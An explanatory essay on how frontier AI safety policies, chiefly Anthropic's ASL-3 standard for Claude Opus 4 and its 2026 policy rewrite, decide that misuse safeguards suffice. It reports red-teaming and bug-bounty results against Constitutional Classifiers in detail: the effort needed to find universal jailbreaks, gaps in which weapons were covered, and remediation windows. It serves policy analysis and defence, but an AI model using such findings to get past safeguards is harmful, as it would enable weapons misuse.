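# How frontier AI safety policies decide that misuse safeguards are sufficient for deployment

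## What a rule about sufficient safeguards has to specify

A frontier AI safety policy sets out how a developer of highly capable AI models will assess and limit severe risks from those models. Many companies call theirs a framework, while Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls its policy a Responsible Scaling Policy. The policies deal mostly with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act outside human control.

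Much of each policy concerns misuse, where a person asks a model for help with something like a weapon and gets it. Before releasing a model that could give such help, a company has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough. Companies first wrote their own rules for that decision, and the European Union and some American states have since written related rules.

### How a safety policy works

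Most policies have an if-then structure. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical case. If a model can meaningfully help novices create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer adds stronger security, controls on deployment and real-time monitoring. The condition is a capability threshold, which describes a level of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. An example would be "the model can guide someone with an undergraduate biology degree through making a known pathogen".

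Such thresholds usually depend on uplift, meaning how much a model raises a person's ability to cause harm compared with the other tools that person has. A model gives uplift if it helps a student complete a laboratory procedure that the student could not complete with a search engine, but it gives almost none if it only repeats a formula from a textbook. Researchers can measure uplift by comparing people who have the model with people who have only the internet. Weapons laws make it legally risky to test people on real weapons tasks, so researchers often substitute harmless ones, such as culturing low-risk bacteria.

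The "then" part consists largely of deployment safeguards, which stop users of a released model from getting dangerous help. A developer can train the model to refuse, watch accounts for suspicious patterns, or vet users so that, for instance, a known virology laboratory gets access that the public lacks. It can also add a classifier, a separate model that reads inputs and outputs and blocks dangerous ones, for example by cutting off an answer about growing a pathogen partway through.

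All of this assumes the developer runs the model on its own computers. Some developers release the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 3. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the classifier and train it to stop refusing requests.

To misuse a hosted model, a user has to get past its safeguards by prompting. A prompt that does this is called a jailbreak. Users have succeeded in the past by claiming to need the information for legitimate research. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in a dangerous field, and might be a block of text that a user pastes in front of any question about pathogens. Universal jailbreaks worry developers more because building a weapon takes a long series of answers. Developers look for both kinds by red-teaming, which means having people or programs try to defeat the safeguards.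 For example, a company might pay ten biologists to spend two weeks trying to extract a forbidden protocol.

The last item in this sequence is the sufficiency criterion, which states what the safeguards must achieve before release is allowed. An example would be "No novice can obtain working instructions for a nerve agent from the released model." The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, separates this criterion from the capability threshold. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) uses one threshold to identify abilities that could enable extreme harm without further safeguards, and a later one to determine whether a model with those abilities is acceptable to deploy with safeguards in place.

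A criterion can concern residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. If a classifier stops 99 of 100 attempts to get a recipe, the attempt it misses is part of the residual risk. A criterion can also concern marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what other available models and tools already pose. A model that explains a dangerous procedure no better than something people can already download for free adds very little risk, however dangerous the procedure is.

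The choice of baseline can decide whether safeguards count as sufficient. The Frontier Model Forum warns that the marginal approach allows "risk creep", in which each release adds a little risk and becomes part of the baseline for the next. If every release may raise an attacker's chance of success by a tenth over what is already available, seven releases in a row could nearly double it. A baseline fixed at, say, 2023 avoids this. The objection to a fixed baseline is that it holds back a careful developer while careless ones proceed, perhaps without making anyone safer.

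An answer rate is the share of forbidden test questions that a model answers instead of refusing. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a company might argue that its classifier stops every known universal jailbreak and that its staff block new ones within a day, and support both claims with test results.

### From the first policies to Seoul

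The idea came from METR, a research organisation (then called ARC Evals) that tests models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic drew on its advice for the first published policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out the general scheme, using bioweapons as an example. If a model could guide would-be terrorists through biology protocols, its developer must ensure "with very high reliability" that users cannot get that help, or not deploy the model. METR did not quantify "very high". It also wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation.

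In that first policy, Anthropic (2023) promised not to deploy models of the next danger level until thorough red-teaming found no risk of catastrophe. The promise had little immediate effect because Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, below that level, though it predicted that the constraint might become relevant within a year or two. It also conceded that it was generally not yet possible to produce affirmative evidence of a model's safety.

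Governments took up the scheme at the AI Seoul Summit. On 21 May 2024, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Those without a safety policy were to publish one before a summit in France in early 2025. Under the text, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company must set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and deploy a model only if it assesses that residual risks would stay below those thresholds.

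A footnote adds that it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached, which is close to requiring falsifiable criteria. But the company does the assessing, and the signatories' only promise about outside involvement was to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part.

Four more companies had joined by December 2025, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies. All twelve described deployment safeguards, and all but Magic's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's stated conditions under which the company would halt a deployment.

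### The shift in 2025

A company can defend a release by arguing that the model is too weak to be dangerous or that its safeguards are sufficient. Until 2025, the leading developers relied on the first argument. Claude 2, for example, could sometimes produce weapons-related information that was hard to find elsewhere, but Anthropic judged that it did so too unreliably to raise the risk much. As long as developers could make this argument, nobody had to apply a criterion for sufficient safeguards to a real product.

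The defence that models give little help with misuse became harder to sustain. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Earlier uplift studies found small effects or none, but they had few participants and tested older models. A newer one found that a model without safeguards gave substantial help, compared with the internet alone, on tasks standing in for acquiring a bioweapon.

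In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections, saying that it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. OpenAI did the same in July, when its *ChatGPT agent System Card* treated the product as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Google DeepMind also added safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which set off an early-warning alert in the same field.

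None of these companies had shown that its model could help a novice through every step of making a weapon, but they said they could not rule out serious help. Some experts doubt that the danger is large, since a novice would still need equipment, regulated materials and practical skill. Even so, the burden of proof had shifted toward showing that release was safe. An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release ChatGPT Agent without comprehensive mitigations. A company that takes that view relies on safeguards to make the release acceptable, so it needs a way to tell whether they work. Bengio and colleagues report that attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they used to, but still at a relatively high rate.

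### Five questions for any rule

A reader who wants to know what a rule about sufficient safeguards amounts to can put five questions to it.

1. **What must the safeguards achieve?** "Reduce risk" is no answer, since a single refusal reduces risk. The rule needs a level, and a baseline to measure it from.
2. **What evidence counts?** Red-teaming by the company's own staff over a weekend and a month of attacks by outside specialists can both appear in a report as "red-teaming".
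3. **Who decides?** Often the decision belongs to executives or an internal committee. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a scoring exercise, gave one company's framework 25% for proof that its deployment measures suffice. The framework described a process for evaluating safeguards but left the verdict to the discretion of an "appropriate corporate governance body".
4. **Who outside the company may check?** Checking may mean reading a summary, reading the full evidence, or attacking the safeguards directly.
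5. **What happens on failure?** The company might have to delay the release, withdraw a model already on sale, pay a fine, or merely publish an explanation.

METR's 2023 scheme divides similar material into limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Its "accountability" includes both faithful execution by the company and scrutiny by outsiders. These are worth separating because a company can have a strict internal sign-off without any outside scrutiny.

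### A measured target, an argued case, a required procedure

A rule can define what safeguards must achieve in three ways, and each can fail differently. The examples here are invented.

A *measured target* is a number that test results must meet. Suppose a released model may answer at most 2% of 500 forbidden questions about pathogens, each combined with a known jailbreak. If testers run the set and count 25 answers, the rate is 5% and the developer has missed the target.

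If the 500 questions are a random sample of all the questions an attacker might ask, a model that would answer 3% of all those questions still has a slightly better than one in ten chance of passing. The rule should therefore state whether its limit applies to the rate observed in the test or the rate across all possible questions. The larger weakness is that a developer can tune its classifier to a fixed list of questions and known jailbreaks, so that passing the test is little evidence of how the safeguards would handle a new attack.

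An *argued case* is a safety case that has to persuade someone. Suppose a developer must show that its released model leaves only a low risk of helping anyone build a chemical weapon. Its case depends on the claim that anyone searching for a universal jailbreak is banned by staff within 24 hours. An outside tester then searches for one from a single account for eleven days, and nobody bans the account. The claim is therefore false, and the case as written fails.

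But the developer can reply that its other safeguards keep the risk low, and no figure defines "low" in a way that would settle the dispute. An argued case can be refuted only to the extent that the developer names in advance the premises its conclusion depends on. However, it can take into account monitoring, vetting and speed of response, which no single answer rate captures.

A *required procedure* is a list of steps the developer must complete. For example, a rule might require two outside firms to attack the safeguards for 100 hours each and a named officer to sign a report on the results, all before release. If one firm worked only 60 hours, or the officer signed two days after launch, the developer broke the rule, and an auditor with no knowledge of biology could find the breach by checking timesheets and dates. But the developer could comply fully even if both firms broke the safeguards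 in the first hour and the officer signed anyway.

Actual rules mix the three. Anthropic's 2023 promise combined a procedure (thorough red-teaming) with a result (no risk of catastrophe). The Seoul commitments call for a procedure that centers on the company's own judgement of residual risk.

### Falsifiable and enforceable

A criterion is falsifiable if one can say in advance what observation would show that it was not met. The 2% limit is falsifiable, unlike a promise of "appropriate safeguards". An analysis of OpenAI's July 2025 launch, *ChatGPT Agent*, criticized the company's standard for protecting its models from theft as so vague that a claim to have met it was "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

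A criterion is enforceable if someone other than the developer can establish a breach and penalise it. The hypothetical 2% limit would be enforceable if a regulator could demand the test logs and fine the developer for any rate above that limit.

Without such a regulator, the same limit could be clear but unenforceable. Suppose a company writes it into its own policy, and the true rate is 5%. The company keeps the 500 questions secret, which is partly justified because a list of good questions about pathogens is itself hazardous. An outside researcher tries other questions and finds a rate of 6%, and the company replies that its test was different. The company may also close the researcher's account, because monitoring that catches attackers can also catch safety researchers.

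If an employee then leaks the real result, the company may still be free to change the figure the next day, because it made the promise voluntarily. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they announce the change and give reasons. As of early 2026, Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether companies follow their policies, little public information on which to base such assessments, and no standardised external audits.

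Enforcement does not guarantee a useful criterion either. A legislature could fine companies for a missing signature on a red-teaming report, and a court could decide such a case quickly without anyone checking how many of the 500 questions the model answers.

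## Anthropic's 2025 deployment standard and its first use, on Claude Opus 4

Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May 2025, was the first model whose safeguards Anthropic judged against its standard for dangerous capabilities. The standard comes from version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect eight days before the release. Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026.

The policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Earlier Claude models all ran under ASL-2, which consists mainly of refusal training, a usage policy and basic detection of misuse. ASL-3 applies once a model can "significantly help" people with an undergraduate science degree or similar background to obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. If Anthropic cannot show that a model is safely below that threshold, it must treat the model as having crossed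 it. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 on this basis.

ASL-3 includes a Security Standard, which deals with theft of the model's weights, and a Deployment Standard, which deals with misuse by users.

### The seven criteria

The Deployment Standard requires Anthropic to have measures that make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability. Anthropic must show that it meets seven criteria.

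The standard first requires threat modelling, in which Anthropic must make a "compelling case" that it has "sufficiently mapped out" the ways an adversary could misuse the model catastrophically. To show that Anthropic had failed, a critic would have to name a likely route to a weapon that the company had overlooked. Even then, Anthropic could treat the new route as a reason to revise its threat models, which it promises to do "as necessary", rather than as a failure. Outsiders can hardly look for gaps because the company keeps its threat models internal.

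The criterion on defence in depth requires "a series of defensive layers", each meant to catch what the others miss. A model with only refusal training would fail, but one with two weak layers might pass, because under the policy the approach only "might entail" catching a high share of harmful requests.

The standard relies mostly on red-teaming. The tests must show it is "highly unlikely" that attackers with "realistic" access and resources could "consistently" get information that "greatly increases" their ability to cause a catastrophe, compared with the other tools they have. Anthropic uses the tools of 2023 as a fixed baseline for this comparison, to rule out risk creep. Suppose a tester with an ordinary account works for a week and gets accurate answers to 30 of 40 questions about producing a pathogen. Whether the safeguards have failed depends on whether a week is a realistic effort,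 whether 30 out of 40 is consistent, and whether the answers greatly help someone who already has a search engine.

According to a footnote, the criterion "does not attempt to specify the exact red-teaming protocol", including the number of hours, the level of access and what counts as a pass. Anthropic's reason is that a principled pass mark would depend on other things, such as how well it monitors users and how fast it responds to jailbreaks. That's fair, since a jailbreak that takes 10 hours to find and works for a day may do less damage than one that takes 100 hours to find and works for a year. But this is a reason to set a pass mark that accounts for both how long a jailbreak takes to find and how long it works, and the policy has no pass mark. The footnote is firmer about models with released weights, for which passing may be "difficult or impossible".

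Rapid remediation means finding and fixing jailbreaks "promptly enough" to keep the system from "meaningfully increasing" an adversary's ability to cause a catastrophe. The policy sets no deadline. Anthropic would presumably fail this requirement if it left a known, effective public jailbreak unfixed for six months, but it is unclear whether six days would be too long.

The monitoring criterion comes closest to being falsifiable. Anthropic must "prespecify empirical evidence" that would show the system operating within "the accepted risk range", and review its performance at a "reasonable cadence". On a strict reading, Anthropic would fail the criterion just by not writing that evidence down in advance.

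The last two criteria cover special cases. Anthropic may give trusted users, such as a vaccine laboratory, a version with weaker safeguards if other controls provide "equivalent levels of assurance". If someone stole the laboratory's login and used it for a month unnoticed, that would be good evidence that the controls don't provide this. When a partner company runs the model on its own systems, Anthropic must document how the model still meets the other criteria. Failing to document this would be a clear breach, but Anthropic keeps this documentation confidential too.

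The criteria require Anthropic to argue that its safeguards are sufficient and to follow a few procedures, but they set no measurable target. Anthropic chose this approach deliberately. According to the policy's change log, an October 2024 revision made the safeguard requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused" so that the company could adapt them as it learned more. A rule about outcomes can be stricter than a list of measures, but only if people can tell whether the outcome has been achieved.

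### From "robust" to "significant obstacles"

The policy requires a written case that the safeguards meet the standard. Anthropic published a redacted version of its case for Opus 4 as the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). The report begins by acknowledging that there may be "multiple ways to reasonably interpret" the standard. It then explains that Anthropic did not choose a numerical target because nobody can calculate the risk from "solid real-world statistics", since the possibility that AI will help someone build such a weapon "remains uncertain and not yet empirically established".

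This is a good reason not to promise that the chance of a catastrophe will stay below one in a million per year, but a much weaker reason not to set a numerical threshold for the safeguards themselves. Anthropic could have required, for instance, that no tester find a universal jailbreak in under 100 hours, and it had measurements of that kind. The threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, since nobody knows how hours of effort translate into attacks prevented, but like a speed limit, it would let Anthropic and outsiders agree on whether it had been met.

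Anthropic instead reads the standard as requiring it to identify the "most salient and high-likelihood paths" by which AI could help people get and use CBRN weapons, and to put "significant obstacles" in those paths. This is softer than "robust", since a determined person might get over a significant obstacle in a week. Anthropic justifies this reading by saying the standard was meant to end the situation that existed when it made the commitment, in which almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak.

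The path Anthropic considers most likely involves a novice who needs "substantial and persistent guidance", with dozens of queries over weeks or months. Anthropic developed this account with the consultancy Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and experts at a Frontier Model Forum workshop. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a companion to the safeguards report, describes making such weapons as skill-intensive, prone to failure and full of bottlenecks. Someone whose procedure fails in week three and again in week six needs a jailbreak that works both times without making the answers worse, and each return gives Anthropic another chance to detect the misuse.

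Much of the case weakens if this assumption is wrong. A person might get a good plan from the model in one afternoon and carry it out over the following months without using the model again. Anthropic raises this possibility, says it is "not in a position to have a confident view" of how likely it is, and provisionally leaves it out of the main analysis. It acknowledges that its safeguards give less protection where a small amount of guidance is enough, or where someone takes a different approach to CBRN weapons from the ones it studied, but it thinks both cases are less likely. Anthropic added in its release announcement that the new measures are not intended to stop non-universal jailbreaks.

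The classifiers were narrower still, initially covering only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. This mattered almost immediately because, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* (2025), the research organisation FAR.AI found a universal jailbreak in a six-hour test. The jailbreak concerned chemical weapons, which the strongest protections did not cover, so it did not refute Anthropic's argument. Someone who had read only the policy, which refers to "CBRN", would probably have counted it as a failure.

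### What testers managed

The main safeguard on Opus 4 was a set of Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples that it generates from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a prototype guarding an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about CBRN weapons. For grading, they made a rubric of the details that recurred in answers from a model without safeguards. Another model checked how many of those details a jailbroken answer contained. An answer passed if it earned at least half the score of a typical unguarded one.

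Testers spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours and submitted 113 reports. None passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an answer from a model without safeguards, no report passed on more than five. They suspect that even these results overstate the attackers' success, because many of the best-scoring answers exploited the grading. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was far from usable as a product.

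Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to estimate how far an attacker would get without a universal jailbreak if making a weapon takes many steps in sequence. Based on their most successful tester, they assume the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. For ten steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer at every step is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. They call the model illustrative. Its weakest assumption is that the steps are independent. An attacker who fails can try again, and a method that worked on one step may well work on the next.

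The same arithmetic is much less comforting for someone who already knows nine of the ten steps, whose chance is 60%. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that the study set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still show "concerning gaps". Anthropic would have to reply that people who need only one or two answers are rare or already dangerous.

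In February 2025 the company opened a similar test to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an Anthropic blog post with the same title as the paper, reports that of the 339 people who got past the first question, four answered all eight, none before the sixth day. In the safeguards report, Anthropic estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. It cites these results as evidence that universal jailbreaks take skill and effort. In the blog post, however, it had judged only one of the four jailbreaks truly universal and one other borderline.

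Four of the 339 participants, or about 1%, succeeded. Participants spent roughly 3,700 hours altogether, an average of 11 hours each, so most gave up long before the 33-hour mark, and nobody knows how many would have succeeded with 50 hours. The hours are a better measure than the success rate, and they seem modest for this threat model, because an attacker prepared to spend months on a weapon can presumably spend a week or so on the jailbreak.

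On the other hand, the testers had help that a real attacker would lack. An automatic grader told them whether each answer was good enough, whereas a novice would have to find out in a laboratory. One question took at least 40 rounds of this feedback. Even people who already had seven answers needed at least three more hours to get the last one. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could have investigated suspicious accounts and patched the weaknesses.

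The rubric scores are harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that unguarded answers scored "consistently much higher" than jailbroken ones that passed, and takes this as a sign that jailbreaks damage a model's answers. On seven of the eight questions, the jailbroken answers earned only about 59% to 75% of the unguarded score, but on the second question they scored higher, 4.8 against 4.4. More importantly, the jailbroken answers averaged within 0.2 points of the pass mark on six questions. Anthropic itself points out that people moved on as soon as they passed, so the scores are weak evidence of how good the answers could have become.

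### The classifiers Anthropic actually deployed

The largest problem with this evidence is that it comes from classifiers other than the ones Anthropic deployed. The deployed classifiers were smaller, and Anthropic wanted them to refuse fewer harmless requests, which could make them easier to beat. They also guarded against biological weapons, while the public challenge was about chemical ones. Anthropic says there is "no guarantee" that the deployed classifiers are equally robust. It also says that some questions are easier to jailbreak than others, and that attackers will adapt as this kind of classifier becomes common.

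Automated tests on the release candidates fill some of the gap. Anthropic combined 25 biology questions with known types of jailbreak to make about 10,000 test cases, and the classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. The new classifiers also blocked 98.3% of the successful attacks saved from external testing of an early system, compared with 93.1% for the earlier classifiers. These are good results, but the tests used old attacks and did not include an attacker who could see what the new classifiers block and try something else.

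Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) invited selected researchers to attack the updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for rewards of up to $25,000. The programme was due to end on 18 May, four days before Claude Opus 4 launched. Together with other red-teaming, it revealed "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks", for which the company says it had effective remedies. Anthropic does not report how many people took part, how long they worked or how many jailbreaks they found. It therefore published very little about human attacks on these classifiers, the closest to the ones it released, although it had documented attacks on the older ones in detail.

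*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) later supplied some of the missing evidence. It describes further attacks on a system of the same general design, with separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. Testers found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer all eight CBRN questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. By their own account, this took them 27 hours on average. This result is somewhat worse than the public challenge had suggested. A newer system withstood such jailbreaks for an estimated 1,736 hours. But experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version that no bounty hunter had fully broken, which suggests that bounty results understate what the best attackers can do.

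### Repairs, and jailbreaks that spoil the answers

Anthropic's case also depends on its claims that it can repair the classifiers quickly if someone breaks them and that jailbreaks tend to make a model less useful. It does not claim that nobody will break them.

Anthropic has to learn of a jailbreak before it can fix it. It pays $1,500 to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks, and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets. It can often fix a weakness within 1 to 10 days by adjusting the classifiers, although a fundamental flaw could take weeks or months. To test this kind of fix, it trained classifiers on variations of attacks from the first half of Sharma and colleagues' red-teaming data. The success rate of attacks from the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Since both halves came from the same study, the later attacks may well have resembled the earlier ones. The classifiers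 also blocked more harmless advanced biology questions, with the share rising from 17.9% to 21.5%.

Anthropic then forecasts that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks will be available for "1 day out of 5–10, or less", which is at most 36 to 73 days a year. Whether this is acceptable depends heavily on the threat model. If a novice needs help repeatedly over several months, the jailbreak will often have stopped working when they return. But fixing a jailbreak the next day won't help if the novice can ask all their dozens of questions on a day when it works.

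The monitoring criterion requires "prespecified" evidence. This forecast is also the closest thing to such evidence in the published case, but Anthropic does not treat it as a limit. If jailbreaks were available "far more frequently" than expected, the company says it would very likely notice and "consider costly remediations". Its monitoring plan lists things to watch, such as leaked logins and sales of jailbreaks, but the public version includes no threshold for any of them beyond which the safeguards would count as insufficient. A "meaningful change" leads to an internal investigation and "appropriate corrective action" within 30 days.

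The evidence that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse comes partly from a small uplift trial. Anthropic asked 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no experience in biology to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a model with safeguards plus a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. Participants had up to 16 hours, and biosecurity specialists graded the plans.

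The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both of the others, while the jailbreak group did about as well as the people with only the internet. This happened even though the jailbreak group got an extra day because of technical problems. The gap between the guarded and unguarded models is informative, since a difference that is significant with so few people must be large. The similarity between the jailbreak and internet groups is much weaker evidence, because with eight people in each group, a standard test would reliably detect only a difference of about one and a half standard deviations. The jailbreak could therefore have given real help that went undetected.

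Anthropic also warns against assuming that the result holds for all jailbreaks, and Cunningham and colleagues later gave evidence for this. On a test of graduate-level science questions, one type of attack cut Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32%, but another cut it only to 49%. An attacker can therefore look for the jailbreak that reduces the model's accuracy least.

### Author, interpreter and judge

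Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the "ultimate determination" that the safeguards suffice. Before going ahead, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that the company consults on changes to the policy. Where the wording is unintentionally ambiguous, the same two people decide what it means. This gives them considerable power, because the standard relies largely on words like "promptly" and "highly".

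Outsiders have a limited role. Anthropic promises to seek advice from external experts, publish summaries and tell the US government when a model needs more than ASL-2. British and American government testers attacked versions of the classifiers. But the annual outside review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic wrote its safeguards report and sent it to the right people without judging whether the report is convincing.

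Anthropic can also change the policy itself. Version 2.2 narrowed the Security Standard so that it no longer had to guard against some kinds of insider it had previously covered. Anthropic said these threats did not warrant that protection. Mowshowitz thought it "dangerously bad form" to make the change days before the standard first applied, even if it was right on its merits. The deployment criteria stayed the same, but nothing would have prevented a similar edit to them.

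Anthropic defends its lenient reading by noting that the policy requires monitoring and rapid repair, which would be pointless if safeguards had to be perfect. This argument is convincing but limited. Anthropic also argues that the policy is meant to be "proportional", and that a stricter reading could force the company to adopt measures with "disproportionate costs relative to their benefits". The prototype that refused 44% of ordinary traffic shows that safeguards can seriously disrupt ordinary use.

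But the stricter readings it describes are extreme ones, in which safeguards must block every path to harm, however unlikely, or work 100% of the time. Anthropic could have chosen a standard between those and "significant obstacles". For example, it could have taken "highly unlikely" from its own red-teaming criterion and said how unlikely it meant. Its appeal to proportion is also awkward, because it has just explained that nobody can quantify the risk, so it is weighing drawbacks it can measure against an unknown. Those drawbacks also soon shrank, so protection that was disproportionate in May 2025 may no longer have been by January 2026. The newer system that Cunningham and colleagues tested resisted attacks better than its predecessor, needed about 3.5% of the computing power and refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

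Mowshowitz doubted that the safeguards would stop a determined attacker, but he praised Anthropic for applying them before it was sure they were necessary. A company that wanted to avoid them could have argued that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Anthropic also published most of the weaknesses described here, which it could have withheld.

If Anthropic had concluded that its safeguards were insufficient, the policy would have required it to restrict the model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could have approved interim measures offering "the same level of assurance", such as blocking some answers or using a weaker model for some subjects. Without such measures, the company would have had to withdraw Opus 4 and replace it with a less capable model, a step it expected to need only rarely. The policy also allows Anthropic to lower the required safeguards if a competitor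 passes the same threshold without equivalent protection, but Anthropic must then acknowledge the risk and press the US government to act. The policy gives nobody outside the company the power to order a withdrawal or impose a penalty.

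## Anthropic's 2026 policy: published risk arguments and outside review

Nine months after releasing Opus 4, Anthropic dropped the rule that would have required it to restrict or withdraw a model with inadequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite in force from 24 February 2026, replaced the seven criteria of the 2025 deployment standard with a published argument about the risks of Anthropic's models. Anthropic publishes a new argument every few months and sometimes lets outsiders review it. The company had revised the policy four more times by 8 July, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect.

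### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Anthropic opened its 2025 policy by describing it as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Apart from a clause about competitors, the commitment applied regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic now considers this a mistake, because the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one company pauses to improve its safeguards and the others carry on, the least careful companies determine the pace of development, and the company that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this scenario has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

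When it announced the rewrite, Anthropic also admitted that its capability thresholds had been much harder to apply than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests it can run, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies ended. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but the uncertain results gave them little reason to, and policymakers had meanwhile turned to competitiveness and growth.

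Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the requirements for future models on its own. It cites the research organisation RAND, which calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to reach, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of having them.

### Its own plan and its advice to the industry

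The new policy contains a table of capability thresholds. The first row largely keeps the 2025 threshold, which concerns significant help for novices, but it covers only chemical and biological weapons. The policy doesn't explain why it drops radiological and nuclear ones.

For each threshold, Anthropic describes its own plan and what it recommends to the whole industry. For this one, it plans to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, controlled access for trusted users, red-teaming and bug bounties. It recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" that individuals and fairly small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the developer's products or stealing its weights. Developers would probably have to show that jailbreaks are hard to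 use reliably and for long.

Anthropic commits only to the plan. It expects to meet the recommendation continuously but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting. That is a good reason not to promise that jailbreaks will never work, but Anthropic could still promise to restrict a model if they start working well.

Even the plan may be weaker than it looks, because according to a footnote, this part of the table only summarises commitments made elsewhere in the policy and in related documents. The nearest general rule in the rest of the policy is that Anthropic will either maintain the safeguards it describes in its reports or disclose noteworthy changes to them. It must also make a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. On this reading, Anthropic could weaken its classifiers somewhat and still comply by disclosing the change. However,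 *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, treats the plan as an explicit commitment, though a "relatively modest" one, and the words "we will maintain" support that interpretation.

The comparison with the first classifiers is easier to measure than most of the 2025 standard, because a tester could run the same attacks against the old and new systems and count how many succeed. But the policy doesn't specify a test, and outsiders would need access to the old system to compare the two themselves. It is also unclear which of the 2025 test results count as the benchmark.

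A company could also pass this test while its protection got worse. Suppose someone invents an attack that beats the old classifiers in one hour and the new ones in two. The company passes because the new classifiers are more robust than the old ones, but an attacker can now get through in two hours. Anthropic's commitment rules out adopting less robust safeguards, but it doesn't require the company to keep up with attackers.

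### Commitments that depend on competitors

In an appendix, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it must delay until its own efforts to reduce risk are at least as good as theirs.

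Neither promise would apply to a model that was excellent at guiding novices through making a pathogen but couldn't automate AI research. Both promises also require Anthropic to know a good deal about other companies. If it has four competitors and one is secretive, Anthropic may be unable to show either that it is ahead or that all the others are careful. In that case, nothing in the appendix requires a delay.

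Another commitment could improve safeguards against misuse. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost, it must make a "significant effort" to do so. It need not delay a release in the meantime. Since version 3.1, the policy has also stated that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances, which it was already free to do.

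### What goes into a Risk Report

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its released models and some internal ones. For each threat, Anthropic describes what the models can do, which safeguards it uses, how well they work, and how much absolute risk remains. It also discusses whether it has crossed the thresholds in the table and, where relevant, whether it meets the industry-wide recommendations. Anthropic has therefore committed to discussing whether its argument is strong enough, but not to ensuring that it is.

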